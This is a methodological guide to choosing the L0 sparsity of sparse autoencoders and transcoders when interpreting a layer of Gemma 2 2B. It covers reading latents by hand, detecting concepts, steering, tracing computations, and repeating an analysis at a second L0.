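Suppose an analyst wants to study layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B and has the five Gemma Scope SAEs with L0 values of 21, 39, 77, 166 and 395. The starting points below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and the test in the last column should decide between them:

| Use | Start with | Then try | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading latents by hand | 77 | 166 | How much of the effect the 20 strongest latents cover |
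| Detecting a concept | 39 | 77 | Precision and recall on new labelled examples |
| Steering | 77 | 166 | Presence of the concept and quality of the text |
| Tracing a computation | 166 | 395 | Share of the effect that passes through the error |

For reading by hand, the number of latents that matter is more important than the number that fire. Lieberum and colleagues estimate it by multiplying each latent's value by the effect of its direction on the model's raw score for the correct next token. They convert the sizes of these products to shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and calculate the effective number of latents as

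$$e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

Four latents with equal shares give an effective number of 4, but if one has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the effective number is about 2.6. Lieberum and colleagues found that the effect spreads out as more latents fire, most of all in the residual stream. If 20 latents still cover most of the effect at an L0 of 166, the analyst can use the denser code, which has a lower risk of mixing, without much more reading. If they don't, an L0 of 77 is more practical. In either case, the analyst should also read passages on which a latent fires weakly, since reading only those on which it fires most strongly can hide false firings.

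To detect a concept, the analyst should choose a latent and its threshold using one set of labelled examples, then measure precision and recall on another. The suggested starting L0 of 39 comes from the first-letter tests, where latents in the first half of Gemma 2 2B were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50. Results for spelling may not apply to other concepts, so the labelled examples matter more than this starting value. The analyst should also measure recall separately for each kind of case, because absorption can stop a latent from firing on some of them.

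The analyst should also train a logistic regression probe on the same labels. Karvonen and colleagues note that simpler baselines outperform SAEs on several of their tasks. If the probe detects the concept better than the SAE and nobody needs to know which latents are involved, the probe is the better choice.

For steering, an analyst should try promising latents from several SAEs, including sparse ones. Steering uses a latent's direction, which is an argument against a very low L0, but it has also worked with an L0 of 10 or 11. He et al. looked for suitable latents in their Qwen3 SAEs by recording which ones fired often and strongly while the model refused a harmful request. They could then steer the models towards refusing with selected latents.

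The refusal count included any response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so it would also include an apology followed by a full answer. An analyst should therefore read some of the outputs, check whether they are still fluent, and compare the results with those of the simpler methods in AxBench, such as a plain instruction in the prompt.

Tracing a computation needs the highest fidelity of the four, because whatever the SAE leaves out may be a step in that computation. The analyst should choose the lowest L0 at which the error's share of the effect is acceptable, and set that limit before looking at the results. A higher L0 makes the analysis harder, since 166 active latents in each of two layers have 27,556 possible connections, compared with 1,521 at an L0 of 39. Most of these connections may be negligible, and the analyst can remove the negligible ones after measuring their effects.

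An SAE at one layer can show only which latents contribute at that layer. To follow a computation through several layers, researchers often use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of an MLP sublayer from its input. If the analyst holds the model's attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on another is linear and therefore easy to calculate. Gemma Scope 2 has transcoders for every layer with target L0 values of 10 and 100. The safer starting point is 100, because errors can build up across layers.

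The suite also has cross-layer transcoders for its two smallest models, with an L0 of 50 or 150. Their latents can write to several layers. McDougall and colleagues found that a prediction could generally be traced through fewer latents and connections with these than with single-layer transcoders. With either type, the analyst should switch off the latents on the proposed path in the real model and check that the output changes as predicted.

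### Repeating the analysis at a second L0

A finding that appears at only one L0 may reflect how that SAE divided up the activations. To test this, the analyst should repeat the analysis with an SAE of the same design, layer and width but a different L0. Latents have no fixed identity across SAEs, so the analyst has to match them by comparing their directions and the texts on which they fire. If a latent's closest match has a similar direction but fires on many more inputs, the change in L0 mainly affected the latent's firing threshold. If the match fires on the same inputs but has a different direction, a description of the latent may still hold, but conclusions about steering may not.

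The two L0 values should be far enough apart to expose a problem. SAEs with L0 values of 21 and 39 could both be too sparse, and their latents could mix features in similar ways, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that a latent matches one of the model's features. Comparing 39 with 166 is more informative, though agreement there wouldn't prove a match either.

Latents can change between training runs even at the same L0, so L0 isn't always the reason a finding differs between SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs trained from different random starting points for one combination of width and L0 at its four selected layers. If the finding varies as much among these SAEs as it does between L0 values, the choice of L0 is probably not the cause of the difference.

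A reader needs the following details to judge the result:

- the language model, layer and site, and the SAE's design and width
- L0, variance unexplained and the increase in the model's loss, all measured on the texts in the analysis
- every L0 the analyst tried, and the test that decided between them
- for edits and traced computations, how the analyst handled the error and how much of the effect it carried
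- the result at the second L0, even if the finding disappeared
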